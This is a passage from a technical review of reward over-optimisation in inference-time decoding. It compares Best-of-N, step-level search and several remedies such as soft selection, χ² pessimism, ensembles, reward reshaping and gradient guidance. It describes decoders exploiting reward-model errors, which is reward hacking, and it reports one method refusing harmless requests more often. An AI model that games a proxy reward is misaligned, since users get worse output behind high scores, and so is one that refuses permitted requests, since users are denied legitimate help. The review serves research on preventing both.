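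Xie and colleagues' dialogue results show that the choice of judge can reverse a conclusion. With the 3B base model, replacing the original reward model with the retrained one lowered the average reward of Best-of-64 from 3.26 to 3.04 but raised its GPT-4 rating from 71.7% to 77.7%. The original reward model probably computed the averages, and it would naturally give the highest scores to responses it had picked itself.

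Independent judges can also disagree. GenARM beat Best-of-16 when GPT-4-based evaluation compared both with the unguided 7B model. But Best-of-16 came out ahead when Xu and colleagues compared both with GPT-4's own, much longer responses and corrected for length. A shared judge is still the more serious problem for measuring over-optimisation, because it will miss the errors that guidance exploits.

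### Search over reasoning steps

In mathematics, decoders often choose between whole reasoning steps, using a process reward model to rate how promising each partial solution looks. In step-level beam search, as *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines it, the base model writes K partial solutions, the search keeps the b with the highest scores, and the base model writes K/b continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete. A mistaken score can therefore remove a good partial solution and leave the search to continue from worse ones.

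Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how often this happens. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. Its score is its true value plus a bounded bias and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each candidate. Let the candidates include n viable and m non-viable ones, and let Γ be the largest gap between a viable and a non-viable candidate's value, including bias. Then for any number λ,

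P(search keeps a non-viable candidate) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)ⁿ · [ 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ᵐ ]

when the search keeps only the top candidate. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate gets a noise term above λ. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate gets a noise term above Γ + λ. When both happen, a non-viable candidate has the top score.

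The risk of choosing a non-viable candidate depends heavily on how many of the candidates are viable. Suppose there are 16 candidates and the viable ones are better by two standard deviations of the noise. If half are viable, the top-scoring candidate is non-viable about 1% of the time. If only one is viable, this rises to about 41%, compared with 94% for a random choice. The risk also accumulates because the choice recurs at every step. A 5% risk at each of ten steps compounds to a 40% risk of losing every viable solution.

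Joo and Klabjan call this over-optimisation, but their noise model alone doesn't imply that a wider search is worse. If the search widens from 16 candidates with one viable to 64 with four viable, the failure rate drops from 41% to about 20%. This matches the earlier result that extra samples don't do harm when the noise is Gaussian and independent. The damage here comes from repeated, irreversible choices. Errors that similar solutions share could make a wider search harmful, and Joo and Klabjan treat those separately. They also define viability very loosely. A partial solution with a mistake counts as viable if some continuation corrects it, however unlikely the model is to write that continuation.

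Evidence suggests that noisy step scores harm search in practice. Joo and Klabjan cite experiments by Cinquin and colleagues (2025) in which tree search guided by a process reward model did worse than simpler methods such as Best-of-N. The gap was wider in deeper searches and on problems unlike the scorer's training data. Joo and Klabjan's own selector balances high scores against variety among the partial solutions it keeps. With the base model and scorer unchanged, it improved step-guided search by 17 to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. Relying less on the scores therefore helped, as one would expect if ordinary search was selecting steps that the scorer had overrated.

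But a poor result from beam search doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples in which beam search does far worse than sampling even though every value is exact. In a simplified case, one first step always leads to a reward of 0.002, while another leads to a reward of 1 once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise to 0, so its average is 0.001. A search that keeps only the step with the higher value ends with 0.002. A decoder that samples each step in proportion to its value takes the second step a third of the time, and exact values at later steps then lead it to the reward of 1, so its average reward is about 0.33. In the paper's example, widening the beam doesn't help unless its width grows exponentially with the length of the response.

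Markovic-Voronov and colleagues tested how much looking ahead adds to their sampler, using a population of 16 partial drafts. The simpler version weights the drafts by the scores of what they contain so far, while the full version also uses trial continuations to decide whether to replace weak drafts. On MATH500, where learned step scores guided the search and correct answers judged it, the full version did better with all three base models:

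| Base model | No guidance (%) | Scores so far (%) | With lookahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 36.2 | 51.6 | 60.4 |

Some of the improvement may come simply from rewriting drafts, which the simpler version does not do. Lookahead added 3.6 to 6.1 points on GPQA. Even without lookahead, imperfect step scores improved accuracy a lot at this population size.

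Markovic-Voronov and colleagues varied the number of drafts only on HumanEval, from 2 to 128 on 82 tasks. The simpler version levelled off at about 73%, while the full version kept improving to 94%. But they used unit tests both to guide the search and to judge the final programs, so over-optimisation would be hard to detect from these results. Best-of-N also levelled off, but it ranked programs by the base model's probability instead of by running tests, which makes it a weak baseline. They don't report how errors in the learned step scores affected the results on mathematics and science.

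### How far the Best-of-N results carry over

Over-optimisation can also occur when the reward steers tokens or reasoning steps, because any decoder that favours high scores also favours overrated text. But token-level guidance finds different reward-model errors than best-of-N does. Suppose a worthless response with a very high score requires five unusual words, each with a probability of one in ten. Best-of-N would need about 100,000 samples to have a good chance of finding it. A token-level decoder could write it in a single response if the score rose with each of the five words. If the score jumped only at the last word, the reward would not steer the decoder towards the first four, and it would probably miss the response.

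A reward model that is safe at N = 1,000 may therefore be unsafe for token-level guidance, and the reverse is also possible. Gao and colleagues' curves don't establish whether token-level guidance over-optimises, because the base model wrote their Best-of-N responses unaided and a retrained model wrote their reinforcement-learning responses. Measuring a curve also takes more work for token-level guidance. One pool of responses gives the whole Best-of-N curve, but each new value of w requires generating and judging new text, which may be why so few researchers have published curves for token-level guidance.

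KL divergence can't be used to convert between the strength of token-level guidance and that of Best-of-N. If guidance shifts each token's distribution by 0.05 nats, a 200-token response accumulates 10 nats, about as much as Best-of-60,000, whether the changes are harmless rewording or exploit the reward model. Best-of-N at 10 nats can't make any response more than 60,000 times as likely, but token-level guidance has no such limit. If it makes a one-in-ten token nearly certain at each of six positions, that sequence becomes up to a million times as likely. Two decoders with the same divergence can therefore differ greatly in how much unusual text they produce and how often they produce the responses that the reward model misjudges most.

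## What restrains guidance from exploiting reward errors, and at what cost?

Several methods keep the true reward from collapsing when the decoder draws thousands of samples. Few clearly beat plain Best-of-N with a well-chosen N, and each needs something extra, such as true-reward scores, a second network or several reward models. The gains are clearest when the reward model is weak, and much of the gain there comes from preventing a loss of true reward.

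We can compare the selection rules using the earlier invented example, in which one response in a thousand is a worthless exploit that scores 2 and ordinary responses score at most 1. The baseline is Best-of-N's peak true reward of 0.94, reached at N = 31.

### Softer selection

Soft Best-of-N, the variant that Aouad and colleagues used alongside ordinary Best-of-N, draws N responses and returns response i with probability

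P(i) = exp(β · rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · rⱼ)

At β = 0 every response is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary Best-of-N. For a fixed β, extra samples only bring the output closer to the reward-tilted distribution, so the true reward levels off.

The highest true reward that guidance can reach depends on the scale of the scores. In the example, with unlimited samples, the best β is about 3 and the true reward is only 0.68, because a score of 2 gives each exploit a very large weight. The decoder can remove this advantage by replacing each score with its percentile among the base model's responses. The exploits then rank just above the best ordinary responses, the best β is about 31, and the true reward is 0.94. Khalaf and colleagues use percentiles in their analysis.

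They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of samples random. The decoder draws a number n from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n + 1 responses and returns the one with the highest score. Averaging the Best-of-N density over n gives the density of the selected percentile u:

E[ (n + 1) · uⁿ ] = (μu + 1) · exp( μ(u − 1) )

This is nearly exponential in u, as the tilted distribution is. At the same average percentile, Best-of-Poisson's divergence from the base model exceeds the tilted distribution's by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore get almost exactly the tilted distribution by tuning a single parameter, μ. Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent over-optimisation by itself, because the true reward can rise and then fall as μ increases, just as it does with N.

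### Calibrating the strength with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues set the strength with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, and looks for the setting at which stronger guidance stops helping. For Best-of-N, with t(u) as the average true reward at percentile u, this is where

∫ t(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, taken from 0 to 1

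The left side is the slope of the average true reward as N increases. In the invented example, the condition reduces to N(N + 1) ≈ 1,000, which gives N = 31. For Best-of-Poisson, the average of t(u) · (u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)) over the selected responses must be zero.

HedgeTune uses a different calculation for soft Best-of-N. For each pool of N responses, it computes the covariance between true reward and percentile under the selection probabilities, then looks for the setting at which the average covariance over many pools is zero. The curve's slope is zero at that setting, but this can mark a trough as well as a peak, and the theorem that limits the curve to one turning point doesn't cover soft Best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues also found that simple estimates were numerically unstable for this method.

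HedgeTune needs true-reward scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response. The scored responses must include exploits, which the guiding reward model overrates. If one response in a thousand is an exploit, a calibration set of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing none, and HedgeTune would then have no basis for limiting N. The same problem would arise if the judge overrated the same exploits.

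In the main experiment, a base model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model scored them. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with clean labels or 25% label noise, using four random seeds for each combination. Noisy labels and smaller datasets both worsened over-optimisation. When the gold reward under Best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, soft Best-of-N with a tuned β reached the same peak and then stayed nearly flat. With some proxies, guidance lowered the gold reward from the start, so the best setting for them was no guidance.

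Soft Best-of-N therefore mainly protects a developer who draws too many samples. In a synthetic test, the researchers reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5% of 60,000 summaries. From N ≈ 50 onwards, tuned soft selection scored about 10% higher than Best-of-N at the same N on their measure of true reward. But a developer could use the true-reward scores needed to tune β to tune N instead, and Best-of-N at its best N reaches the same peak with less computation. Khalaf and colleagues had gold scores for about 10 million responses on their 800 test prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well calibration works with only a few hundred scores.

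### A penalty that limits rare responses

InferenceTimePessimism, the method of Huang and colleagues, changes the penalty for departing from the base model. Let w(y) be the factor by which guidance multiplies a response's probability, so w(y) = q(y | x) / p(y | x). The method maximises

E_q[ r(x, y) ] − (γ/2) · E_p[ (w(y) − 1)² ]

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. (Huang and colleagues call it β.) Half the average of (w − 1)² is the χ² divergence, which also equals half of E_q[w] − 1. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of w, so the χ² penalty is much higher for making a rare response very likely.

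To find the best weights, write the expected reward as E_p[w · r] and add a constant ν that keeps the average weight at 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

r − γ(w − 1) − ν = 0

Weights can't be negative, so the solution is

w(y) = max( 0, (r(x, y) − c) / γ ), with c = ν − γ

Responses that score below the cutoff c get no weight. Above c, the weight rises linearly with the score, whereas in the reward-tilted distribution it rises exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely as it was before guidance. With the same penalty strength (β = 10), the limit for tilting is about 22,000 times.

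The decoder samples from this distribution in four steps:

1. Draw N responses, score them, and find the cutoff c that makes their average weight 1.
2. Calculate the largest possible weight, M = (R − c)/γ, where R is the maximum reward.
3. Go through a set of N responses and accept each with probability w/M, returning the first one accepted.
4. If the decoder accepts none, return one extra response from the base model.

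The average weight is 1, so the decoder accepts about one response in M. A larger N makes the search more likely to succeed and improves the estimate of c, but it doesn't change the target distribution, so the method doesn't keep getting worse as N grows. In Best-of-N, by contrast, N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. With the first method, quality can still fall somewhat as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level.

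With δ² as the reward model's mean squared error and C as the coverage coefficient, the guarantee is, apart from constant factors,

shortfall ≤ √(C · δ²) + γ · C + δ²/γ

Choosing γ = δ/√C makes all three terms equal, which matches the lower limit for any decoder. Developers rarely know C or δ, so they usually have to tune γ. The method also needs more samples than Best-of-N at its best N. For δ = 0.01, with C and R both 1, the formulas give about 100 samples for the method and 22 for Best-of-N, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the invented example, γ ≈ 0.03 gives a true reward of 0.88 with unlimited samples, which is below the 0.94 of a well-tuned Best-of-N but far above the level to which Best-of-N collapses.

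Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using Phi-3-Mini and the four reward models described earlier. The table shows InferenceTimePessimism's percentage increase in accuracy over the unguided model and, in brackets, its difference in points from Best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 (+6.5) | −0.7 (+4.9) | 3.4 (+0.1) |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 (+1.5) | 14.3 (+6.7) | 18.4 (+3.0) |
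| Llama-RM | 12.0 (−0.1) | 24.5 (−0.9) | 41.5 (−0.3) |
| ArmoRM | 12.4 (−0.7) | 21.1 (+4.9) | 26.7 (+5.0) |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, where accuracy was 5.6% below the unguided level with Best-of-N and 0.9% above it with InferenceTimePessimism. That gain is no larger than its error, so InferenceTimePessimism removed the harm without making OASST useful. Most of the other differences are within the combined error, which is about 1.4 points on GSM8K, 6 on MATH and 8 on MMLU. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best γ for it but kept N fixed at 8,192 for Best-of-N.

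They suggest that right-or-wrong tasks give the new method little room to improve. For such a task, an ideal policy samples correct answers in proportion to the base model's probabilities, so it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. When no single factor is much larger than the average, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal. Grading whole proofs instead of final answers might show a larger difference, but they didn't test this.

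### Distrusting unfamiliar responses

The χ² penalty treats all responses with the same score alike, whereas *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the score of each response that looks unfamiliar. The paper adapts a reinforcement learning method that gives an agent a bonus for reaching states that a small network predicts badly, but it replaces the bonus with a penalty.

The small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features, T(x, y), taken from one of its hidden layers. Its training data are ordinary responses by the base model, without any labels for correctness. It should therefore predict well on typical responses and badly on unusual ones. The decoder returns the response with the highest

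r(x, y) − λ · ‖ P(x, y) − T(x, y) ‖²

where P(x, y) is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both the reward and the prediction error are standardised first.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model, and varied N from 1 to 512. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K training questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the best N and at N = 512.

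| Selection by | GSM8K: best | GSM8K: N = 512 | MATH-500: best | MATH-500: N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best | BIG-Bench Hard: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, but these are relative increases, and the larger one compares the best penalised result with the unpenalised result at N = 512. They also describe steady improvement with N, although accuracy at N = 512 is 1.5 points below its peak. Unlike most remedies, the penalty beat Best-of-N at its best N, by 3.3 points.

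Most of that gain came from the penalty alone. Choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward gave 80.3% at N = 512. On the other two benchmarks the penalty alone beat the combination, so adding OASST's scores made the selection worse there. Like a majority vote, the method tends to select typical responses, so a vote would have been a useful baseline in the main comparison.

One of the paper's examples suggests that answer format also matters. Among 1,000 responses to a question about laundry, OASST gave the highest score to a long solution that was wrong and lacked the required answer line. The penalty moved that solution down to 996th place. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th place to first. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better reasoning rather than better formatting.

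Making the small network more accurate didn't improve the penalty. The networks that predicted the features best reached 78.4 to 80.2% at N = 512, compared with 81.3 to 82.2% for simpler ones. The more accurate networks probably did worse because they also predicted unusual responses well. Predicting the features of a random network, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, gave at most 74.9%. Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on Best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, under strong assumptions.

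The penalty measures unfamiliarity rather than error, so it would count against an unusual but correct solution and can't catch a mistake that the base model makes all the time. Yu and colleagues used it with only one reward model. But they also ran plain Best-of-N on GSM8K with two small Skywork-Reward-V2 models, and accuracy eventually fell with both as N grew. Liu and colleagues had seen no such decline with these reward models at N up to 32, but their rising curves didn't show that larger N was safe.

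### Combining or repairing reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using an experimental design that Khalaf and colleagues later followed. They compared averaging the scores with two more conservative rules: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Both conservative rules practically eliminated over-optimisation in Best-of-N, with or without 25% label noise, and improved performance by up to 70%.

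Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion the same year in *Helping or Herding?* They compared ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning with ensembles whose members also had different pretraining seeds. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best. But neither eliminated reward hacking, because all members of an ensemble shared some errors.

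In the invented example, suppose that taking the ensemble's lowest score removes every exploit except the 10% that every member overrates. Exploits become ten times rarer, but the best N rises only from 31 to about 100. The ensemble delays the decline, but enough samples will still include responses that exploit the shared errors. Another drawback of taking the lowest score is that one member's mistake is enough to reject a good response.

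Mixing families in an ensemble should help more than mixing seeds, because members with different backbones and preference data share fewer causes of error. The advantage of different pretraining seeds suggests this, as does the fact that UltraRM and the Skywork models often score different responses highest. But disagreement helps only when at least one member is right, and a much weaker member could make the ensemble worse. Averaging scores from different families, or taking the lowest, also requires putting them on a common scale.

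Neither of the 2023 studies tested mixed families. The closest evidence is Iyengar's comparison of language-model judges, in which a majority vote helped on GPQA but barely helped on MATH-500. The benefit of variety may therefore depend on the task.

A developer can also improve a single reward model. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), Lochab and Zhang add a small network to an existing reward model. The network assigns an energy to each possible score for a response, and plausible scores get low energy, so it represents a distribution over scores instead of one number. Before training the network, they drop comparisons in which the reward model disagrees with the label. This removes noisy labels, but it may also remove evidence of the reward model's own mistakes. The refined scores did better on reward-model benchmarks and delayed reward hacking in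 reinforcement learning.

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses reward-guided decoding, the same search that causes over-optimisation, to generate responses that the reward model scores wrongly, then adds them to the model's training data. The retrained reward models were more robust without losing quality on ordinary responses. However, retraining corrects only the errors that this search finds, and a different decoder or a larger N may find others.

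### Capping and reshaping the reward

One simple remedy in token-level guidance is to cap the score. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this with ARGS and Qwen3-8B on helpful and harmless dialogue, raising the guidance strength from 0.5 to 2.0. GPT-4, which had no part in the decoding, compared the guided responses with unguided ones on 300 prompts. Stronger guidance led to over-optimisation. The average proxy reward rose, but the share of guided responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%.

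Capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the average proxy reward but gave better GPT-4 ratings at high strengths. With the cap at 2, over-optimisation disappeared over the range tested. A cap can also limit how far guidance departs from the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and B, tilting at strength β makes no response more than exp(β · B) times as likely, so the KL divergence is at most β · B nats.

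A cap leaves open how to distribute rewards below it. Wang, Lin and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer chooses the reward passed to the decoder, and the decoder responds with the tilted distribution for that reward. If s(y) is the reward passed on and r(y) the original one, then raising s(y) changes the average original reward at the rate

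β · q(y) · ( r(y) − E_q[r] )

This is positive for responses that are better than the guided average and negative for worse ones. The best choice is therefore to give the maximum B to every response above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold m has to equal the average original reward of the resulting output. The method estimates it from a sample of responses or candidate tokens by solving

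E_p[ k(y) · ( r(y) − m ) ] = 0

where k(y) is exp(β · B) above the threshold and 1 below it. The left side falls steadily as m increases, so repeatedly halving the search interval finds the answer. In practice, Wang, Lin and colleagues use a smooth version, B · σ(α · (r − m)), because a sharp threshold overreacts to small differences in score.

The theory assumes the original reward is the user's actual preference, so it doesn't model reward errors. But the threshold still protects somewhat against them, because an extremely high score counts no more than a moderately high one. In the invented example, with unlimited samples, a sharp threshold gives a true reward of about 0.92 at its best setting, compared with 0.68 for tilting by the original scores.

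In the main experiments, reshaping raised the average reward in all six combinations of dataset, base model and decoder, by 0.10 to 0.32 with ARGS. However, the reward model that guided decoding also computed these averages. GPT-4 rated the reshaped output at least as good as ordinary guidance in 67% of cases. Ties count as successes, so two equally good methods would also score 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties. The result suggests an improvement but doesn't measure its size.

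Tests with a separate reward model as judge are more informative:

| Guiding reward model | Judging reward model | Ordinary guidance | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The gain persists in each case, but it is small in the last row, where the two reward models disagree most often. Wang, Lin and colleagues also added random noise to the guiding scores, and reshaped guidance performed almost as well as before. Independent noise is the least harmful sort of error, so that test provides little evidence about exploits. With ARGS, reshaping adds about 0.03 seconds to a response that takes 14 seconds.

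### Steering with gradients

Best-of-N can only choose among responses that the base model writes unaided. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses the reward model's gradient to change what the base model writes. The base model generates text until its prediction of the next token has very high entropy. The method then uses the gradient to choose a "nudging token", inserts it, and lets the base model continue to the next high-entropy point. It tries up to eight versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

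The gradient estimates how replacing a token would change the reward. The published formula appears to have the wrong sign, since it picks the token expected to reduce the reward most. This is presumably a notational error, because the candidate segments scored higher on average than ordinary samples.

The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct guided by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. HEx-PHI contains harmful requests, and here each response began with a phrase agreeing to help. The second row gives the share of harmless requests in XSTest that the model refused.

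| Measure (%) | No guidance | Best-of-64 | Gradient guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HEx-PHI | 54.0 | 34.3 | 26.2 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest | 6.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 84.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

Gradient guidance reduced harmful responses the most, but it refused harmless requests nine times as often as Best-of-64. Some refusals were odd, such as declining to give Minnie Mouse's home address. Its reasoning gains over Best-of-64 are small given the sampling error of about three points on tests of 100 and 210 questions. With a 3-billion-parameter base model and a weaker reward model, the two methods tied on ARC-Challenge and scored within half a point of each other on MMLU-Pro.

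When Lin and Zhang replaced the gradient-chosen tokens with ordinary sampling, harmful responses rose from 26% to 38%, while accuracy fell by only one or two points. The gradient therefore matters most when the base model rarely writes a good response by itself, such as when the response has already agreed to a harmful request.

Lin and Zhang also tested resistance to over-optimisation on MMLU-Pro. As N increased from 2 to 48, Best-of-N's proxy reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. With gradient guidance, accuracy kept rising as the number of versions per segment increased from one to eight. They attribute this to the small number of candidates, which makes the decoder less likely to select one with an extreme and misleading score. If they are right, the method's robustness depends on keeping the search short. A longer search could exploit errors that Best-of-N doesn't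 reach, because gradients can lead to high-scoring text that the base model would almost never write.

Running time depends on response length. Gradient guidance took 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,293 for Best-of-64, but it was slower on short dialogue responses (252 minutes compared with 201). It also needs the reward model's weights, so developers who can only request scores can't use it.

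### Requirements and costs

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | Reward models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune | True-reward scores for calibration | Scoring the calibration set; with soft selection, more samples for the same peak | 32 trained versions of one 44M model |
| InferenceTimePessimism | A known maximum reward and a tuned γ | More samples than Best-of-N at its best N | 4 |
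| Caution | The reward model's internal features and typical responses | Training a small network and running it on every response | 1 |
| Ensembles | Several reward models | One scoring pass per member | Several, from one family in each study |
| Stackelberg reshaping | A reward limit and a tuned shaping strength | Very little during decoding | 4 |
| Gradient guidance | The reward model's weights | Backward passes and more refusals of harmless requests | 2 in the main tests |
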